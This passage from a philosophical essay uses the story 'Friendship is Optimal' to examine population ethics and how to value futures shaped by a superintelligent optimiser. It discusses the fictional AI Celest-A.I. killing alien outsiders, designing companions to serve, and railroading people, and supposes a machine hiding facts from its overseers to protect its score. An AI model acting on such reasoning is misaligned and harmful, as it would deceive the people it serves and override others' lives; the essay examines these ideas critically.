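So people who think it good to add one blissful person may still oppose adding a thousand moderately happy people to a happier population. Because they cared about averages, participants also tended to think that adding 1,000 people at −90 would improve the smaller civilisation when everyone in it was at −100. This would double the number of people in extreme misery and help nobody, which is a good reason not to treat these intuitions as reliable.

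In another experiment, 461 participants were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 people at 70, but preferred the 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at 50. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may want the average to reach some minimum, however large the population. If that minimum is between 50 and 70, it is unclear whether a world full of companions at 60 would meet it.

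In one experiment, only 47 per cent of participants recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 people at 40 have the same total happiness. But those who did the sums correctly also preferred the smaller, happier group, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the preference. A more important limit for this question is that none of the added people in the experiments existed to please someone else.

### Companions who are glad to serve

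According to the TV Tropes entry for *Friendship is Optimal*, David's romance with Butterscotch started when he stood up for her against bullies in the game. When the machine later gave her a mind, it kept most of her history but rewrote parts, including the constant bullying. She is now a conscious being whose past, tastes and probably affection for David come from a machine that was thinking mainly of him. The entry also says that former humans can have a relationship with any or all of the ponies in their shard.

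The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that making someone like Butterscotch needn't wrong her. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), he imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make a person to almost any specification, including one who loves doing laundry. Nobody chooses their own basic desires, so being given this one doesn't make her a victim, though we may feel that it must. Evolution gave us a taste for sugar and a love for our children, and we don't think this makes our pleasure in them false. Nor has the designer deprived the laundry lover of a better life, because choosing a very different character would have created somebody else.

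This makes Butterscotch's case very different from enslaving Ruth, who had plans of her own. But we can't excuse every way of creating someone by pointing out that she would not otherwise have existed. Gregory Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), described a couple who conceive a child to sell it into slavery. The child's life is worth living, and the couple would not have had the child without the sale, but they still seem to have done something terrible. Petersen can answer that the child will want to be free, whereas Butterscotch has no wish to leave.

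Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the missing wish can be part of the wrong. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), he and Mara Garza consider a conscious space probe whose makers designed it to want to dive into the Sun and die there for science. The probe is delighted with its mission. They object that its designers gave it too low an opinion of its own life. If a being matters as much as a human, they argue, its makers should enable it to appreciate its own worth and leave it free to explore other values and perhaps reject the ones it started with.

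Suppose Butterscotch could have a life worth 90 in another shard, rather than 60 with David, and that her leaving would make David's life worth 5 less. She might reasonably stay, because people often give up opportunities for someone they love. But if Celest-A.I. designed her so that she could never consider her own 30-point gain, she stays because of that design, not out of generosity.

The machine supposedly values Butterscotch and David equally, but this offers her limited protection. If the machine gives her an overwhelming preference for whatever David wants, it can weigh their preferences fairly and still decide every question in his favour. On a plain desire-satisfaction theory, both are doing well. A critic has to say either that self-respect is good for Butterscotch whether or not she wants it, or that designing someone without it is wrong even if it doesn't harm her.

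Petersen's argument is more convincing if the designer leaves the companion able to change her mind. A person who loves laundry but can think about it, try other work and leave is much like someone who grew up wanting to be a baker. But if Butterscotch could leave, she might, and then David would be miserable. A machine that satisfies David's values would have to take that risk if he wanted a companion who was free to leave, but would otherwise have no reason to.

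### Taking the matter from somebody else

So far, creating the companions has made nobody worse off. Now suppose the machine has run out of spare matter and can run the 900 companions only by taking apart 1,000 outsiders, each of whom has a remaining life worth 40. If it leaves the outsiders alone and creates nobody, the total is 8,000 + 40,000 = 48,000. If it replaces them with the companions, the total is 62,000. On the total view, it should replace them, and it makes no difference that the 40,000 would go to people who already exist and the 54,000 to people it would have to create.

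On a person-affecting view, the replacement is clearly worse, because 1,000 people each lose 40 and nobody gains. On the average and critical-level views, the answer depends on whether the dead still count. If they don't, replacing the outsiders with companions raises the average from 43.6 to 62. The average would be even higher, at 80, if the machine killed the outsiders and created no companions. Defenders of the average view usually count everybody who ever lives, so that the view doesn't recommend murdering anyone who is worse off than average. The table does the same, giving each dead outsider 0 and, for simplicity, ignoring their lives up to now.

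| View | Outsiders left alone | Outsiders replaced | Verdict on replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 48,000 | 62,000 | Better |
| Average | 43.6 | 31 | Worse |
| Critical level of 50 | −7,000 | −38,000 | Worse |
| Person-affecting | | Outsiders lose 40,000, nobody gains | Worse |

With a critical level of 50, killing the outsiders loses all 40,000 points of their remaining welfare, while creating the companions adds only 9,000. But replacing the outsiders is worse only while each companion takes a fairly large amount of matter to run. If the same matter could run more than 4,000 companions, at 10 points each, replacing the outsiders would be better on this view too.

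Antifrustrationists can also object to the killing. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, notes that an antifrustrationist can believe an early death can leave someone worse off. The machine would frustrate an alien's strong preference to see her children grow up. However, her death would also prevent all her later frustrations. If dying leaves preferences with a strength of 25 unmet, and a full life would have left 30 unmet, an antifrustrationist who considers only her must prefer that she die.

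People who find this arithmetic beside the point probably think the outsiders have a right not to be killed. One way to include that right is to subtract points for each killing. In the original example, subtracting more than 14 points per outsider makes the replacement worse. But if the machine becomes able to run 9,000 companions on the same matter, the replacement adds 500,000 points, so the deduction would have to exceed 500 points per outsider. If the machine's technology keeps improving, the gain from replacement will eventually exceed any fixed deduction.

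A rule against killing works differently. Nozick called such a rule a side constraint, which limits what someone may do to reach a goal and isn't part of the goal itself. A machine whose goal was to minimise killing might kill 1,000 peaceful outsiders to prevent a war in which 2,000 others would die. A side constraint would forbid this, though the machine could still look for another way to stop the war. Someone can accept this constraint and agree that the world with 62,000 points is better, but deny that the machine may bring it about by murder.

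The rule would also give the machine a reason to look for other materials. If it found enough lifeless rock to run the companions and left the outsiders alone, the total would be 102,000, more than under either original option. In Iceman's story, galaxies contain plenty of lifeless matter, so most of the killing is probably avoidable. But a ban on killing wouldn't by itself stop Celest-A.I. from dimming the outsiders' sun or persuading them not to have children. The outsiders would also need a right to enough land, energy and independence to go on living as they choose.

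### Minds that are cheap to please

On the total view, Ruth isn't safe either. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue that some future minds, which they call super-beneficiaries, could get far more welfare from the same resources than humans can. Such minds might need very little energy, think much faster than we do, enjoy things more intensely or have preferences that are easy to satisfy. Copying one might take only minutes.

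Suppose the matter that gives Ruth a life worth 80 points could instead run 1,000 of these minds, each with a life worth 60. Replacing her would lose 80 points and gain 60,000. Ruth might have approved when the machine used this reasoning to turn outsiders into companions, but now the same reasoning supports replacing her. Raising the critical level to 50 wouldn't change that, since the new minds would still add 10,000 points.

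Nozick had raised a similar objection to utilitarianism with his utility monster, a creature that gains much more from whatever it consumes than anyone else loses. If only total well-being matters, the rest of us should sacrifice ourselves to it. Parfit thought the example was misleading because nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than a very good human one. A million people who are each quite happy are much easier to imagine. Since digital minds could be numerous as well as have intense experiences, the objection no longer depends on imagining a single creature with a life that good.

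Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. On the total view, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it might also be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because such a civilisation would be so rich that even a tiny share would make every human wealthy. The compromise is attractive for people who aren't sure which view is right. But a machine that maximised the total would still take the last 0.01 per cent, so humans would need a rule or an agreement that the machine couldn't break.

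In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that a machine should judge the future by the values of humans who are already alive. Making new people who are easy to please would then not raise its score. In the example, the score would stay at 8,000 no matter how many companions the machine made, unless they improved the lives of the 100 uploaded people.

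This protects Ruth from super-beneficiaries but doesn't protect the outsiders. If having companions raised each uploaded person from 80 to 81, the machine would count the gain of 100 points and ignore the outsiders' loss of 40,000. It might spare the outsiders if the uploaded people cared about aliens, since that would be one of their values. If each of the 100 people had a preference of strength 5 that the outsiders live, killing the outsiders would frustrate preferences worth 500 points, more than the 100 gained. But the outsiders' survival would then depend on human sympathy, and the machine might be able to avoid the 500-point loss by not telling anyone about them.

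A similar problem arises for Butterscotch, because a rule that counts only people who were alive at the start would forever ignore any suffering she experiences. If the machine instead starts counting each new person when they come into existence, Butterscotch is protected, but so would be a trillion super-beneficiaries if somebody else created them. It seems more reasonable to separate whom to create from how to treat those who exist. The machine could give no credit for creating happy people and still count everyone fully from the moment they exist.

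### Outsiders who want something else

Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, argues that the preferences of those outside should count for something in themselves. Clippy is an imagined machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. We naturally think we are better than Clippy because we want better things, such as love and understanding. Carlsmith thinks we should also treat those who want other things better than Clippy would. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, even if we see no value in anything they care about.

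He borrows an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow aliens. Fridman wants their society to be different, partly because they have something like factory farms. He could escape and overpower them, but he agrees that he wouldn't slaughter them all on the way out. Celest-A.I. is in much the same position when it meets a weaker civilisation, but it slaughters its people.

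Carlsmith changes the case so that the aliens are peaceful, feel no suffering and very little happiness, and spend all their resources on paperclips. On the total view, someone with enough power should take over and use the resources to create more happiness. Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, although he might move to another planet. The case for interfering is stronger when the aliens torture someone, because torture violates another being's boundaries, while wasting their own resources does not.

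Carlsmith imagines a group of people in our own society who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they keep boxes of paperclips in their garages. Few of us would think we had a right to confiscate the boxes and spend the money on concerts. We tolerate people who collect stamps or listen to noise music without first checking that they couldn't enjoy something else more, and we would object to a neighbour who wanted to control what everyone kept in their garage, even if he had excellent taste.

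Carlsmith still thinks some uses of the universe are better than others. If the paperclip lovers honestly acquired most of the galaxies and filled them with paperclips, he would consider it a catastrophic waste. He also thinks that pure preference utilitarianism, which tries to act on everybody's preferences equally, fails in the cases of sadists, paperclip maximisers and people who might never exist. A sadist's wish to hurt someone can't be a good reason to let him, and a machine that had to serve every possible person would have endless work to do for people it didn't have to create.

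Carlsmith's approach leaves hard questions about who owns what. The outsiders presumably have a claim to their own planet, but it is less clear that they have a claim to an empty planet nearby that they might want in a thousand years. He admits that the ethics of boundaries is full of such problems, and asks, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Still, many cases are easy. If a machine needs matter and finds one inhabited planet among a hundred empty ones, it doesn't need a complete theory of property to see that it should start with the empty ones.

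Carlsmith also asks who should have a say in a shared future. Yudkowsky's proposal for an idealised standard consults all of humanity, partly out of fairness. If conscious artificial minds with different values already lived among us, Carlsmith thinks fairness would probably require consulting at least some of them. Leaving them out because they aren't human would be speciesism, and doing so because their values differ from ours would be a reason to leave out many humans as well. The same argument applies to Butterscotch once she exists, and to the aliens, who existed long before Celest-A.I. found them.

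We could treat outsiders this way without giving them an equal share of everything. At a minimum, Carlsmith says, we shouldn't kill, enslave or oppress them, and we should help them on their own terms when we can easily do so. He suggests that we try to be creatures that aliens wouldn't need to fear if they learned they were about to create us. The aliens in Iceman's story have good reason to fear Celest-A.I. It spares only one species, and only because that species fits a definition that a game designer on Earth wrote without aliens in mind.

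## Good compared with what, and by whose standards?

An alien about to lose her planet compares Equestria with the life she already has. Ruth compares it with Earth, and a dying woman who uploads may compare it with no life at all. Readers who call Equestria a utopia or a horror often don't say what they are comparing it with, so some of them may disagree less than they think.

### Four comparisons

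Suppose human extinction is worth 0, the best achievable future is worth 1,000 and Equestria is worth 50. These values and the others in the table are invented.

| Alternative | Its value | Equestria, at 50, is |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0 | Better by 50 |
| Today's world, continuing as it is | 2 | Better by 48 |
| No optimiser, and people manage well | 200 | Worse by 150 |
| The best future within reach | 1,000 | Worse by 950 |

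Someone who accepts every row can consistently say that Equestria is 25 times as good as today's world and also a catastrophe, because it wastes 95 per cent of what was possible. Similarly, if a surgeon saves a dying man but carelessly leaves him blind, the man is much better off than he would have been without the operation but much worse off than he should have been. Readers who called Equestria a hell but preferred it to the present may have meant something like this.

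Today's world may be a low standard. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If so, almost any happy future without factory farms would be an improvement. Celest-A.I. does end factory farming, but by destroying the animals.

Extinction is an even lower standard, but people can disagree about whether Equestria avoids it, since the last human dies. Moorhouse and MacAskill count the end of the human population as extinction only if no morally valuable successor replaces it. By that definition, Equestria isn't extinction if the ponies are conscious and their lives matter. Someone who follows Cohen might still call it extinction.

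The comparison with a future without any optimiser depends on who refrains from building one. If only Hanna had refused, another programmer would probably have released something worse, whereas people would have kept control of their future if nobody had ever built one. Suppose Hanna's refusal would have had a 10 per cent chance of leading to the future worth 200, and would otherwise have led to extinction, worth 0. Refusing would then have had an expected value of 20, less than Equestria's 50. It would have had the higher expected value only if the chance of the good future were above 25 per cent.

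The forum user jbash called Celest-A.I. a relatively good outcome and doubted that the most likely outcome would be as good. This judgment compares Equestria with what people will probably get, so someone can agree with it and still think Equestria would be a terrible waste.

### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

In 2022, Nate Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven grades. They use "the universe" to mean the part that humanity could reach before meeting a border that advanced aliens defend.

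| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | The future realises at least 95 per cent of its potential value |
| Weak utopia | It loses more than 5 per cent, but is at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations running on computers, where lives are safer and more fulfilling |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
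| Conscious meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | In the same range, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not nearly as bad as possible |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Most residents of Equestria live better than a fairly happy person did in 2022. If the machine uses its galaxies to run many such lives, a hedonist could call the result a "weak utopia." But Soares's description of a weak utopia includes people becoming more fully themselves without anyone railroading them, and Celest-A.I. railroads people constantly. Someone who cares a lot about this might rate Equestria one grade lower, as "pretty good." Someone who doubts that uploads are conscious would choose "unconscious meh," and someone appalled by the slaughter of the aliens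 might choose "weak dystopia."

Soares's scale is also a poor fit for the aliens because it measures from an empty universe, and Celest-A.I. found an inhabited one. Suppose the inhabitants of some galaxy would have had lives worth 80, and the ponies who replace them have lives worth 50. The ponies' galaxy is 50 better than an empty one, but 30 worse than it would have been if Celest-A.I. had stayed away.

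Soares also guessed how well humans would do if they never built superhuman machines and no aliens conquered them. His odds, which he called off-the-cuff, imply about an 82 per cent chance of a utopia, usually a weak one. He still said this would be a huge tragedy compared with how good the future could be. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that aliens or their machines would eventually overpower humans who had no such machines. So he could welcome an optimiser both as protection and as a way to reach something better, though he would want a different one from Hanna's.

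### Wonderful, and far short of the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a future most people would call ideal could miss most of the possible value. On their scale, near-term extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future, one better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go, is worth 1. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two. If you would be equally happy with Equestria for certain or with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, then Equestria is worth 0.3 by your standards. They call a future mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth at least 0.9.

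Their main test case is a world they call common-sense utopia. In this world, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and neither animals nor digital minds suffer much. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) admit that intuition strongly favours this world over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but they think the intuition is mistaken.

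Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a world could have serious flaws its people wouldn't notice. Slavery and the subjugation of women often didn't seem wrong at the time, even to the victims. A future society could similarly own digital beings who deserve rights, act on the wrong theory of welfare, or settle one solar system when it could have filled galaxies with happy people. It could also engineer its members' preferences so that they were delighted with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

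One flaw could remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several features rather than their average. Suppose a future is scored on ten independent features, such as happiness, freedom and variety. If nine are perfect and the tenth scores 10 per cent, the average is 91 per cent but the product is 10 per cent. If all ten score 80 per cent, the average is 80 per cent but the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

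In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, a future's score is the product of five features, each scored at random between 0 and 1. Each feature averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 999 in every 1,000 scores about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person whose life goes well in every way except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. That person's overall wellbeing may be much closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best life.

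The comparison is plausible, but the result depends heavily on how many features are counted. If each feature scores 80 per cent, multiplying five of them gives 33 per cent of the possible value, and multiplying twenty gives about 1 per cent. Two philosophers could agree about everything in a future and still score it very differently, because one counts freedom as a single feature and the other divides it into freedom of speech, movement and work. Multiplication also makes a future worthless if any feature is completely missing, which is more plausible for consciousness than for variety. Averaging has the opposite fault, since with ten equally weighted features it gives 90 per cent to a world that has everything except consciousness.

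Carl Shulman raised a more practical objection in a comment on the forum summary. He argued that if value is extremely fragile, people who fix one feature of the future will still get many others wrong, so the future will remain far from the best. He thinks there is more to gain by protecting futures in which people would otherwise get things right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that this is true if people must get a hundred features right, but may not be if they must get only five right.

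Moorhouse added that features needn't vary independently. Suppose each of ten features has an even chance of being perfect or worthless. If they vary independently, the chance that all are perfect is 1 in 1,024, but if they succeed or fail together, it is 1 in 2. A single optimiser could link them this way, which would make its designer's mistakes far more harmful and her successes far more valuable.

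A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. Celest-A.I. is also highly skilled, but aims to satisfy values through friendship and ponies, which may be a different target from the best future.

The happiness of Equestria's residents is no less real if Equestria achieves only a tiny share of the possible value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worries that describing futures as fractions of the best makes good ones sound barren. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than the world today. One reader in the thread argued that since people probably won't reach the best future, they should aim for very good ones that are easier to reach.

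### A ceiling on value

Many people feel that once a world is good enough, making it larger or better matters less and less. On a bounded view, value has a ceiling that no world can exceed. A simple version gives a world with *x* units of good things a value of

*x* ÷ (*x* + 1)

so that 9 units are worth 0.9 and 99 units are worth 0.99. If Equestria has 9 units, it is already close to the ceiling, and a future with eleven times as much good in it is only slightly better. A bounded view also avoids some reckless gambles. If value simply grows with resources, even a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, can be better than the certainty of common-sense utopia.

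Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a ceiling helps as much as it seems to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, anything humans add is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so doubling the good that humans add about doubles its value. A ceiling makes Equestria nearly as good as possible only if the ceiling is fairly low and applies to the difference that humans make.

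The comparison also depends on whether the ceiling applies to good and bad separately or to what remains after subtracting the bad from the good. Suppose Equestria contains 10 units of good for its residents and 1 unit of bad for the aliens it destroys, while a smaller Equestria contains 5 units of good and harms nobody. If the ceiling applies separately, the larger Equestria is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the smaller one is worth 0.83, so the smaller one is much better. If we subtract first, the larger Equestria has 9 units left and is worth 0.90, so it is better than the smaller one, still worth 0.83, even though it destroys the aliens.

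Moorhouse and MacAskill object to both methods. With separate ceilings, a civilisation that filled the reachable universe could lose half its value by devoting one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star system, to bad things. If we subtract first, a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equal happiness cancel out, and adding one happy solar system makes the total mostly great, which seems too large an effect for so small an addition.

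In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill suggests another reason for a ceiling on value: there are only so many kinds of good experience. He compares them to the colours on a wheel. Each good experience lights up its own colour and those next to it, but each near-copy adds less light, and so less value, than the last. A world of varied excellent lives can therefore be better than one with the same number of copies of the best life.

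As a simplified example, suppose there are nine kinds of experience, the value of each follows the formula above, and no light spreads to neighbouring colours. Ninety units of welfare spread evenly over all nine kinds are worth 9 × 10/11, or about 8.2. Ninety units of a single kind are worth about 0.99, and no number of further copies could raise that above 1. Equestria has many kinds of experience, from learning magic to running a coffee shop, but its pony rule excludes others, however many galaxies the machine fills. Equestria therefore stays below the maximum possible value even if every resident is perfectly content.

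MacAskill thinks very bad worlds are the most serious problem for his view. If there is also a limit to how bad suffering can be, then once there is enough of it, more suffering of the same kind adds almost nothing bad. It could then be better to create a huge number of miserable people and one barely happy person than to create nobody. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to mapping and scoring experiences at all, because it holds that value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about. If that is right, a machine could produce every experience on the map and still leave out the discovery that made human variety valuable.

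### Who is right, the residents or us?

Each of these scores depends on a standard of value, and the residents' standard may differ from ours. After a few centuries, nearly all of them approve of Equestria by values that Celest-A.I. helped to form, while we may disapprove by our current values. This resembles the conflict between one person's earlier and later preferences, but here the question is whether the world is good, not whether someone's life is good for her.

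A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If Ruth says that Equestria is a good world and a critic on Earth says it isn't, they can't both be right. Neither Ruth's approval nor the critic's disapproval makes the world good or bad, though her approval may be evidence that it is good, especially if she has become wiser. The critic may be as blind to his own mistakes as slave-owners were to theirs. A realist still needs a way to tell whether the machine has improved Ruth's judgement or damaged it, because she and the critic will both feel sure they are right.

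On the simplest subjectivist view, to call a world good is to say that you approve of it. Ruth and the critic then both speak truly, and neither contradicts the other. That seems odd, because they sound as if they disagree. Subjectivists can reply that Ruth and the critic disagree in attitude, since Ruth wants there to be such a world and the critic doesn't. The critic needn't change his judgment just because billions of ponies will one day approve, since he is judging by his own attitudes, not theirs. More careful subjectivists appeal to what someone would approve of after full reflection, so Ruth and the critic could both be wrong about what their own values imply.

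A relativist thinks that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, usually a community's. On this view, Equestria may be good by its residents' standards and bad by present-day Britain's, and neither set is correct for everyone. Lars could still be mistaken, because his opinion doesn't determine his community's standards. But Celest-A.I. could make its own work good by Equestria's standards just by changing what most residents value.

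Relativism doesn't require us to accept the result. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman imagined beings from outer space who don't care about human life. He thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, but that we could still regard them as dreadful enemies and fight them. The aliens in Iceman's story could take the same attitude to Celest-A.I.

It would matter less in practice who is right if everyone came to agree after enough thought. In the discussion below their summary, MacAskill and finm consider three possibilities: hardly any beings with different preferences would come to agree, humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or machines, or many humans, aliens and machines would all agree. The second is a common view, but they think it less plausible if the best future is a very narrow target. Similar preferences wouldn't be enough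 to make humans agree on exactly the same view. That would take something else, such as better arguments for the correct view, which might persuade aliens and machines too.

### When another human gets exactly what he wants

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether other humans' values are much safer than a machine's. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Two sets of values can match in ordinary cases but differ greatly in extreme ones. A machine that searches every possible world for the one it rates highest will probably find an extreme one, so if its values are slightly wrong, the result could be as worthless to us as a universe of paperclips. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to humans as well as machines.

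Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral views to train lines that share a track through a city and then head to towns far apart. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repeated bliss or life in an experience machine, outcomes that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value.

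How much two people disagree about the best future depends on how each combines the things they value. Suppose Ben and Carla can each have a machine divide 100 units of resources between pleasure and knowledge. Ben values a unit of pleasure at 1.1 and a unit of knowledge at 0.9, and Carla's values are the reverse. Ben's machine spends everything on pleasure. If Carla adds the value of pleasure to that of knowledge, she scores the result at 90 out of a possible 110, or 82 per cent. If she multiplies them, she scores it at 0, because it contains no knowledge. Yet she and Ben might have agreed about nearly every policy on Earth, where pleasure and knowledge usually rise together. The case for treating other humans as paperclip makers is therefore much stronger if values multiply than if they add.

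Reflection might lead Ben and Carla to agree. But Yudkowsky holds that reality doesn't correct values in the way it corrects false beliefs, so a machine that reflects on its values could end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also be true of humans. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but he has seen no argument that these similarities are enough to make their values converge. A realist who thinks that good arguments draw people towards the truth has more reason to hope for convergence than an anti-realist does.

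The argument ultimately implies that Carla should trust nobody but herself with the future, and not even herself after she reads a book or falls in love, because either might slightly change her values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he questions several of the argument's assumptions. One reader of the essay objected to the related idea that adding powerful beings with different values always makes things worse for us. If that were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems wrong.

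Carlsmith thinks much of the danger comes from imagining that one person or machine rules everything and pursues its values to the limit. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody has enough power to impose their favourite universe on everyone else. Dividing power isn't enough by itself, since many machines that each maximize a different office supply might still leave nothing we would value. Good people also need enough power to protect what they care about. In Equestria, Ruth and Lars can live in separate shards without agreeing about what a good world is, but neither has any power over what Celest-A.I. does with the rest of the universe.
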